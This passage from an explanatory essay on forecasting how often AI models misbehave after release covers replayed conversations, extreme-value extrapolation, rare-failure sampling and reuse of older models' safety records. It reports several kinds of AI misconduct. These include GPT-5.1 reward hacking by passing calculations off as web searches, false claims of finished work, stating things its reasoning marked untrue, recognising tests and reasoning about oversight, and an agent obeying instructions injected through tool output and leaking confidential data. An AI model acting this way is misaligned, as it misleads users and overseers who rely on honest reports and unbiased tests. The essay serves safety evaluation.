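The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which also provides the best evidence for the method. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum, such as working out a rent rise, and passes that off as a search. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means earning the reward given in training without doing what the reward was for. Jayjader, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, quotes OpenAI as explaining that a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the same passage, calculator hacking made up the majority of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

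GPT-5.1 also did this when it answered GPT-5's old conversations, which is why Williams and colleagues think their audit would have caught it in time. Old conversations can evidently bring out a fault that the old model didn't have, but it's unclear how often this will work. The researchers already knew about the fault when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They themselves call the result limited evidence.

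By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was a known behaviour, so only its rate had to be forecast. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, compared with a rate of 11.0 in GPT-5.2, which would have suggested that OpenAI had nearly eliminated it. The actual rate was about three times that of GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues took a further measurement after the release and had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of its own real conversations. Here the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any gap between this self-simulation and the actual rate comes from the setting. Any gap between the self-simulation and the forecast comes from the older conversations. The two factors multiply:

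actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / self-simulation) × (self-simulation / forecast).

In some categories the two errors partly cancelled each other out, so a good forecast may be partly due to luck. The largest errors came mainly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least 8.

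The researchers suspect that the worst errors arose because they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this. If they are right, these errors are an engineering problem and later forecasts should be better. A developer can also check for such problems before a release by simulating the model already in service and comparing the result with its real record. If the simulation gets a category badly wrong, the forecast for the next model deserves little trust in that category.

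The error from using older conversations may also shrink. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period for variety, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

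Two other measures came from the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before it answered. One was how often it remarked that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from these tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The other was how often it reasoned about the oversight process, a behaviour the researchers call metagaming. It did so in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

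These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations lack the usual clues that a model is being tested, but they don't prove that GPT-5.2 behaved in the simulation exactly as it would with a user. Two of the three measures count only what the model writes down, so they would miss a model that noticed a test and didn't say so, or one that behaved well because it suspected a test.

### Simulating tools

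A chatbot only has to write a reply, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time the developer simulates the task, the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the output that the command would probably have produced. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

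In a test of the simulation's realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and guessed which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulator fooled it in 11.6% of cases without the additional material and in 49.5% with all of it. Simulated GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as the real one. When OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same sessions before its release, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

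This is encouraging, because the setting was the main source of error in the chat forecasts. But a sharper judge might still find differences that this one missed. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model approaches the task quite differently, which a more capable model is likely to do.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To test how well an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations anonymously. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations.

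Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor with public data could therefore tell a rare fault from a common one, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models was safer.

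The graders use a model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read it. For these kinds, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, though a difference that size could be chance. Forecasts based on WildChat may also be more accurate for OpenAI's models than for a competitor's, because all of WildChat's conversations come from ChatGPT users.

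### From a small sample to the worst query

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues try to get past this kind of limit by learning more from each query. Testers usually ask a question once or a few times and record whether the model failed. But a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe answer on the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put about 90 safety prompts to several models repeatedly. Models that looked similar after a few answers per prompt could turn out to have quite different failure rates.

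For each query in a small test set, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 3% and one with 0.001% will probably both pass a single trial, but the first is much more worrying. From these measurements, the researchers estimate the highest elicitation probability among the far larger number of queries that the model will receive after release.

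In one experiment, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts that set up Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in sales, medicine or some other field, with various personalities. Under each system prompt, Claude answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which was misaligned. A question might be whether to carry out changes that would temporarily shut the model down. The elicitation probability was the probability that Claude would choose the misaligned option, so a value above 50% meant that Claude preferred that option.

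Estimating the worst case from a small sample is an old problem. Engineers who build flood defences may have 50 years of river levels and need to know the worst level in 1,000 years. They use extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of a large sample tends to follow one of three patterns, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. Since a probability p can't exceed 1, they first convert it into a score that has no upper limit:

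ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Under the Gumbel pattern, its logarithm is close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Among n queries, the worst should be roughly at the score that only one query in n exceeds, where S = 1/n. Putting this into the equation gives

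ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and converting the score back gives the forecast pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

In practice, this means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a company tests 1,000 system prompts. The probability of the misaligned choice is 5% at the level that one prompt in 100 exceeds and 15% at the level for one in 1,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 3.00 to 1.90, a factor of 0.63, and the company can continue the series. (Jones and colleagues would use ten points, but two are enough to show the method.)

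| Number of system prompts | −ln p | Probability of the misaligned choice under the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 5% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 15% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 30% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 47% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 62% (forecast) |

In this invented example, no system prompt in the test made Claude prefer the misaligned option, but with a million different prompts in use, the company should expect at least one to do so.

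In the real experiment, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had reached 50%. The share of system prompts that would cross 50% was harder to forecast, with a typical error of a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000.

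Jones and colleagues also ran experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. These estimates are coarse, but without them a tester who has seen no failures would have only an upper bound.

The forecasts could be worse in practice for several reasons. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. The method assumes a Gumbel pattern, which happened to fit, but the theory allows two others. The researchers tested extrapolations of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic means a factor of a million or more. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas a developer can only approximate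 the queries a system will receive after release.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Two papers from October 2026 address the narrower problem of estimating the failure rate for a single prompt when failures are too rare to count. If the rate is one in 100,000, a tester needs several hundred thousand answers to see more than a few failures, and a person or an automated system has to check each answer.

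*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure more common, measuring how often it then occurs, and calculating from that the rate in the unaltered model. The method needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. At every step of an answer, both versions assign a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Safety training has shifted these probabilities away from the failure. The method shifts them back, past where they were before safety training, until failures are frequent.

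Let α be the position along this path, with −1 for the safety-trained model, 0 for the original and positive values for the exaggerated versions. At a suitable position α\*, the researchers generate about 1,000 answers and measure the failure rate P\*. They also calculate the slope s, which is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, from the word probabilities in the failed answers. If the slope stays about the same along the path, the failure rate at any other position β is

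P(β) = P\* × e^((β−α\*)s).

In the main example, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, writes a line of code that compares two secret codes. The ordinary way to do this is unsafe because it can take longer when more characters match, and an attacker can learn from the timing. The safe way reveals nothing through its timing. At α\* = 4.5, the model chose the unsafe way in 124 of 1,024 answers, or about 12%. If we assume a slope of 1.5 for illustration, the original model would fail at a rate of 0.12 × e^(−4.5 × 1.5), or about once in 7,100 answers. The safety-trained model, which is one step further away, would fail about once in 32,000.

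Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. The evidence so far comes from one small model and short pieces of code. Outsiders can't apply the method to most commercial models, because they would need the full word probabilities of both versions.

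Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but alter which partial outputs it continues. If 98 of 100 half-finished stories look harmless and two are turning nasty, their method discards some of the harmless ones and copies the nasty ones until there are 50 of each. The model then continues all 100. The two nasty stories represented 2% of the total probability, so each of their 50 copies counts for 0.04%. If ten of the copies end in the failure being measured and none of the harmless stories do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.04%, or 0.4%.

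These weights keep the estimate correct on average however the method sorts the stories, but poor sorting makes it less precise. In a test on a very small story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. When Liu and colleagues sorted the stories at random, they needed more than five times as many. Even with the best version, the estimates varied so much between runs that a single run would be a poor basis for a decision.

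The method's main strength may be that its samples stay useful when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues broadened the definition after generating the stories. Most versions of their method still came within about 2% of the true rate, while two competing methods, which steer the model towards one particular failure, gave estimates about 60% too low.

Both papers start from a given prompt, so a developer still needs real conversations to know how often people will send anything like it. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A future simulation could sample risky-looking conversations more heavily and then correct the result for that oversampling, much as Liu and colleagues do with their weights.

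### What these methods cannot reach

None of these methods can sample requests that people have not yet thought to make. If a new model can run a company's accounts for a week without help, customers will give it work that they never gave its predecessor. The old conversations contain no examples of that work, so a larger sample of them wouldn't help. The four GPT-5 models were similar enough for old conversations to remain useful, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

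The simulation replaces only one answer, so it can also miss problems that develop over long interactions. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from simulating several turns. But some harms build up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, and others appear only when an agent works for a long time. After a series of incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI created new tests from the failures it had seen in use, and it argues that tests should match the length of real tasks.

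People who attack a model also change their approach when it fails. Someone who wants help with fraud reads the refusal, rewrites the request and tries again. Recorded conversations can't adapt in this way, and the attacks in them were fitted to the old model. Jones and colleagues likewise studied attackers who don't adapt. For this kind of danger, developers still need testers who try to break the new model.

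The rarest failures are hard to forecast even with extrapolation. Jones and colleagues can forecast a behaviour that never occurred in the test, but only if some test queries had a slightly raised probability of producing it. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless a document contains one particular phrase, and no query in the sample contains that phrase. Every measured probability would then be close to zero, and a line through the ten highest would not reveal the failure.

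## How much of an older version's record carries over?

GPT-5.1 was ChatGPT's newest model for about a month. Williams and colleagues sampled its real conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and their sample for GPT-5.2 starts on 11 December. Few models will stay in service long enough to build up a long record of their own if assessors ignore the records of earlier versions, but assessors who count those records in full can miss a fault that is new in the latest version.

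Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has handled 50,000 conversations without a dangerous dosing error. By the rule of three, the hospital can put the failure rate below about one in 17,000. Then the vendor replaces the underlying model, and the hospital has to decide how many of those 50,000 conversations still count as evidence about the new version.

### The old rate as a forecast

The simplest way to use an old record is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues compared this assumption with their deployment simulation, in which the new model answers the old one's real conversations. They had predicted that the simulation would give better forecasts. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average.

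The average depends heavily on one category, in which the model states as fact something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning. GPT-5.2 did this in 268 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 322, while the simulation had forecast 127 for GPT-5.4. The registered analysis mistakenly used 74 as GPT-5.2's rate, which put the simulation slightly ahead on average. It's therefore safest to call the overall comparison a draw.

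The individual categories show a clearer pattern. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
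| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In the first three rows, the rate changed little and the old rate was the better forecast. In the next two, the rate fell by more than half in one and nearly half in the other, and the simulation predicted most of the fall. In the last row, both methods missed a large rise. Across all 20 categories, 11 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the better forecast for 8 of those 11, but for only 3 of the other 9.

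Part of this is unavoidable, since a forecast of no change will do well where nothing changes. But nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The old record predicts poorly where something has changed, which is mostly what a developer wants to know about when deciding whether to release a model. A forecast of no change can never predict that a fault will become more common.

The older version's record is still useful because its errors are rarely very large. In the published figures, GPT-5.2's rate was within a factor of two of GPT-5.4's in 13 categories, while the simulation's estimate was that close in 15. At worst, GPT-5.2's rate was off by a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

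A developer can also combine the old version's real rate with the simulation, by multiplying that rate by the simulated change between versions. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 36.5. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so the simulation was about a third too low. The combined forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. For the nine categories of harmful content with published figures for both models, the combined forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old rate alone. Nine categories in one release are too few to prove that the combination is better, but it takes almost no extra work to try.

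### Changes within the life of one model

All of this assumes the old model had a single rate, but rates often changed more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. In the weekly figures from Williams and colleagues, this was true of the typical category, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger. So an ordinary release may change most rates no more than a few ordinary weeks do, but the biggest changes tend to come with a new model.

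Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation, and some of it must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages roughly 27,000 conversations a week. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, unsafe help with self-harm would appear once or twice in a week's sample, so the measured rate could double or drop to zero by chance.

### Proven in use

Manufacturers of safety-critical equipment have long argued that a component is "proven in use", meaning that it has served long enough without dangerous failures for its history to support its use in a new product. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow such arguments. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how ISO 26262 treats existing software components among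 its supporting processes, alongside change and configuration management. These topics belong together because a carmaker can't claim ten years of service for a component without showing that the component is still the same.

The component's use has to match as well. The usual statistical methods for such evidence assume that the probability of failure will be the same in future as it was during the recorded service. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) that, under this assumption, any change to the system or its usage invalidates the old evidence. Few AI products would meet this condition, since retraining the model, changing its system prompt or giving it to a new group of users would each count as a change.

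Other assessors go to the opposite extreme and count the old record in full. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) writes in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that some guidelines let evidence from before a change support claims about safety after it without specifying how much weight that evidence should get, which invites overconfidence. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly points out that a self-driving fleet with good safety statistics may still become dangerous if the next software update introduces a serious fault.

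A detailed record is more useful after a change. Salako and Muhammad describe a log for a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each entry gives the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. If the car will now drive only at night, an analyst can pick out the night-time entries. In their example, the monitor made 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were missed dangers. They find that even cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The hospital has a similar problem if its old record lumps together needless warnings and missed overdoses.

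### When the new version is probably no worse

Regulators in several industries already accept comparisons with an older product. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The FDA's 510(k) route requires a new medical device to be "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before. They set out to calculate how much confidence in the new system such a claim can support when the assessor isn't certain the claim is true.

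Suppose the hospital knows that the old version failed once in 1,000 uses and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case compatible with this, the new version fails as often as the old one if the claim is true, and every time if it is false. The average risk at the next use is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

This is the same two-part bound as for a new system, with the old version's failure rate in place of the developer's claim. Most of the bound again comes from the assessor's doubt, and a little failure-free use of the new version removes most of that doubt. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is also only 99% sure of the old version's rate. The bound starts at about one in 9 and improves to one in 195 after ten failure-free uses and to about one in 960 after 1,000. It never gets below one in 1,000, because the assessor claims no better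 rate for either version.

They also warn that a shortcut that looks cautious can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might reuse her probabilities for the old version's possible failure rates as her prior for the new one. In one of their examples, the old version's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 uses of the new version without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about one in 112,000, while the worst case compatible with her beliefs is about one in 38,000. The gap arises because an improvement may have turned a terrible system, which would have failed during those uses, into a mediocre one that could survive them.

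### How many old uses count?

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues ask how confident an assessor can be that a new version's failure rate is no higher than a required rate r when the old version has a clean record but its true failure rate is unknown. Their key assumption, which they call unconditional improvement, is that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate.

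She also needs some initial confidence that each version meets a stricter rate, ε. If the old version's clean record is extremely long and the new version has had n clean uses, her confidence is at least

φ(1−ε)^n / [φ(1−ε)^n + (1−φ)(1−r)^n].

Before the new version has any record of its own, n is 0 and this comes to φ, her confidence that the change did no harm. So however long the old record is, it can't raise her guaranteed confidence in the unused new version above φ.

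Suppose the hospital requires at most one failure in 1,000 uses. Before it sees any record, it is 80% confident that each version fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and 95% confident that the change did no harm. The formula then gives the right-hand column below. The middle column ignores the old version and uses 80% in place of φ.

| Clean uses of the new version | Confidence without the old record | Confidence with a very long clean old record |
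|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| 3,000 | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The old record helps most at the start, when the hospital needs it. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that may be free of faults.

The table also lets us answer the hospital's question about its 50,000 conversations. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. Each clean use of the new version multiplies the odds by about 1.0009, so raising them from 4 to 19 takes about 1,730 uses. The old record is therefore worth at most about 1,730 conversations with the new version, and a record of 50 million would be worth no more. Better evidence that the change was harmless would raise this limit, to about 3,560 at 99% confidence.

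Frequent replacement quickly lowers the maximum confidence that an old record can support. If the vendor has changed the model five times since the hospital built up its record, and each change had an independent 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all five were harmless is 0.95^5, or 77%. That is below the 80% the hospital had without any record, so on this calculation the old conversations add nothing.

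The assumption made by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is "unconditional" because it requires the same confidence in the change even when the old system was excellent. Without this requirement, a longer clean record can lower confidence in the new system. Suppose the hospital instead buys a model from a different company, and knows only that this company's models are no worse than its old supplier's in 90% of comparisons. A very long clean record then suggests that the old model was exceptionally good, which is when the new one is most likely to be worse. The researchers discuss an earlier example in which confidence in the new system rises until the old one has had about 500 million clean uses, and then falls.

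Similar reasoning applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer, when 9% of situations are difficult instead of 14%. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. A hospital shouldn't apply this ratio of roughly eight to one to a new model, because it depends on the numbers chosen for the example and the paper leaves software updates to later work.

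### Are new models usually no worse?

These calculations depend on how often a change does harm. Sometimes the design gives good grounds for confidence that a change is safe. If a vendor leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that can only block dangerous doses, any dangerous dose that gets through would also have got through before. The filter could have a bug, or staff could grow careless because they trust it, but 95% confidence seems reasonable.

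Retraining doesn't guarantee that a new model will be no worse than the old one, so an assessor has to look at how earlier releases turned out. Williams and colleagues publish real rates for nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, for a total of 27 comparisons. The new model's rate was no higher than the old one's in 13 of them, or about half.

Many of the increases were tiny, so a weaker claim holds more often. The rate no more than doubled in 21 of the 27 cases, or 78%. An assessor could therefore assume that the new model is at most twice as bad and require a failure rate in the old record that is half the one she needs. But 78% is still below the 80% initial confidence in the hospital example, so even the weaker claim would add nothing there. The comparisons also aren't independent, since one release can raise several rates together, and dosing errors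 may behave differently from harmful content.

I don't expect the figures for one company's chatbot to hold for every system, so a vendor that wants credit for an older version's record should publish the same comparison for its own releases.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU

The European Union also gives developers some credit for similarity. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says these are a small number of companies with the most advanced models.

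These developers must normally have independent experts evaluate a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer whose model counts as "similarly safe or safer" also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model.

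Some exemption of this kind makes sense. If a company releases a slightly cheaper version of a model every few weeks, a full outside evaluation each time would take up experts' time that could go to examining something new. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult, and one of the criteria is comparable performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Two versions of a model can score the same on a test even when their behaviour has changed a lot. OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism showed no difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, yet support for extremism in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. The behaviour was still rare, and the code covers much graver dangers. But tests for those dangers can also be too easy or too hard to separate two models, and then the scores will match whether or not the models are equally safe.

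A model with a new architecture (internal design) that matches its predecessor on every benchmark is similar if judged by scores alone. The predecessor's record still couldn't support a proven-in-use argument for it, because it is a different product. The reliability calculation requires knowing how often changes of this kind have done harm, and a developer making one for the first time has no such history. Outside evaluation is most useful in this case, so matching scores shouldn't be enough to avoid it.

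New tools are easier to overlook because the model may stay the same. A benchmark that tests the model without tools will give the same score before and after the change. But GPT-5.1 could pass off a calculation as a web search only because it had a browser. Suppose the hospital's vendor keeps the old model but lets it enter prescriptions directly instead of only suggesting doses to a doctor. The 50,000 conversations are still good evidence about its advice, but they include no prescriptions it entered itself, so it has no record on that task.

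## Should new systems face broader tests?

When an AI system has no record on a task, such as entering prescriptions, a hospital has to rely on tests. One proposal would require a system without a record to pass tests across more behaviours and situations than an established one, and would ease that requirement as the record grew. The proposal concerns test coverage, the range of behaviours and situations the tests sample, rather than the number of tests in each.

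Years of use show where an old system tends to fail. If a hospital's AI assistant has twice confused milligrams with micrograms, the staff know to test doses thoroughly before the next update. With a new system, nobody knows which failures to test for, which is how OpenAI missed its model's flattery in April 2025.

Suppose a new assistant has one fault, which lies in one of 100 areas of use, and the hospital can run 30,000 tests. If the hospital runs 300 tests in each area, and the assistant fails at rate p in the faulty area, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1−p)^300. If the hospital instead runs all 30,000 tests in one area chosen at random, it has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty one.

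| Failure rate in the faulty area | Chance of finding the fault with 300 tests in each area | With 30,000 tests in one area picked blindly | With 30,000 tests in the faulty area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 1% | 95% |

Spreading the tests beats a blind guess in every row, but concentrating them can be better when the hospital has some idea where the fault is. If the fault shows up once in 1,000 uses, concentrating on one area is better if the hospital is more than 26% sure that the fault is there. An old system's record can often justify that much confidence, but for a new system the hospital would need some other reason to suspect a particular area. An established system still needs some broad testing, because its record shows only the faults that people noticed.

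### What breadth costs

By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure in one area put the failure rate there below 1 in 10,000. If the same tests were spread evenly over 100 areas, each area would get 300, which would only put its failure rate below 1 in 100. The hospital would need 3 million tests to reach 1 in 10,000 in every area.

A chatbot can produce 3 million answers fairly cheaply, but someone has to grade them. At a minute each, a pharmacist would need 500 hours for 30,000 answers and 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, for 3 million. Automated graders are much faster. But according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), AI graders can be inconsistent from one run to the next and may share the biases of the system they grade.

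A clean run across all 100 areas does prove more than the 100 separate bounds suggest. The chance of seeing no failure anywhere is the product of the chances for each area:

(1−p₁)^300 × (1−p₂)^300 × … × (1−p₁₀₀)^300.

The chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% once the 100 failure rates add up to more than about 1 in 100. The system could therefore fail once in 100 uses in one area, but only if it almost never failed in the other 99. If every area gets the same amount of use, the overall failure rate is the average of the 100 rates, which is at most 1 in 10,000. The hospital would get the same bound for a single area by running all 30,000 tests there. Spreading the tests across areas tells it less precisely how often the system fails in any particular one.

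Real use is uneven, which weakens the overall bound. If discharge letters make up 20% of conversations but get only 300 tests, they could still fail once in 100, which alone would bring the overall failure rate to 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. The hospital can avoid this by sampling in proportion to use, so that discharge letters get 20% of the tests. If 30,000 tests then produce no failures, the overall rate is again bounded at 1 in 10,000, however uneven the use.

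But proportional sampling provides very little evidence about rare areas, and some of those are the most dangerous. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a drug dose for a newborn, only three of the 30,000 tests will. Even if the assistant answers all three correctly, its failure rate on these questions could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence (from solving (1−p)³ = 0.05). Over a million conversations, it would get about 100 such questions and might answer 63 of them wrongly. The overall bound would still hold, because these failures add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, which counts a wrong dose for a newborn the same as a badly worded letter.

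### Broad screening, then deep follow-up

The hospital can get some of both by testing in two stages. It might first run 100 tests in every area, using 10,000 tests, then put the other 20,000 into ten areas where a failure could be severe or where the first answers looked worrying. If all the tests are clean, the bound is about 1 in 700 in those ten areas and about 1 in 33 in the other 90. The drawback is that the first stage has only a 63% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, compared with 95% for 300 tests. That seems a good trade for a hospital, because it learns much more about the areas where a mistake could kill someone.

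The Singapore AI Safety Institute also recommends starting with a small sample to find early problems and then scaling up. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a similar cycle in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, using their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework, a method for testing AI agents. The small model Qwen3-8B failed four of 24 invented office tasks. Twice it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in tool output, once it sent confidential data outside the organisation, and once it forwarded personnel records under emotional pressure. The researchers then marked all tool output as untrusted and blocked risky actions, such as sending messages, to simulate waiting for human approval. With these safeguards, the model failed only one of the same 24 tasks.

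A better score on the same 24 tasks doesn't prove much, since Qi and colleagues had designed the safeguards around those failures. They then added the safeguards to 13 other systems and used 100 tasks, 76 of them new. All 13 systems improved, but Qwen3-32B's severity-weighted failure rate fell only from 46% to 44%, mostly because users had asked it directly for things it should have refused. These results suggest that different systems share many weaknesses. If so, testers can use what they learned from other systems to decide where to look first in a new one. Broad testing of each new release would then take less work, though this approach wouldn't help with a fault that no earlier system had.

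A more serious problem is that models can recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all the traditional ones. If a model recognises 99% of 30,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound goes from 1 in 10,000 back to 1 in 100. Replayed conversations avoid much of this problem, but testers still have to invent requests that people haven't made yet, and invented situations are probably the easiest to recognise. Testers who use both kinds should report the results separately. Making invented tests more realistic also helps. The Singapore institute advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters.

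After release, real use begins to replace tests in the busiest areas. If reviewers have checked a million conversations, an area with 1% of the use accounts for 10,000 of them. If none of those went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate there is about 1 in 3,300, and another 300 tests would add little. An area that comes up once in 100,000 conversations accounts for only ten, so it needs tests almost as much as it did at release. The testing requirement should therefore ease area by area, and it may hardly ease at all in areas that are rare but dangerous.

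The number of tests may rise as a system builds a track record. Developers should turn each failure they find in use into a permanent test, so that an update doesn't bring the fault back. An established system can therefore face more tests than a new one, though it needs a less extensive search for unknown faults.

### What existing schemes ask of new systems

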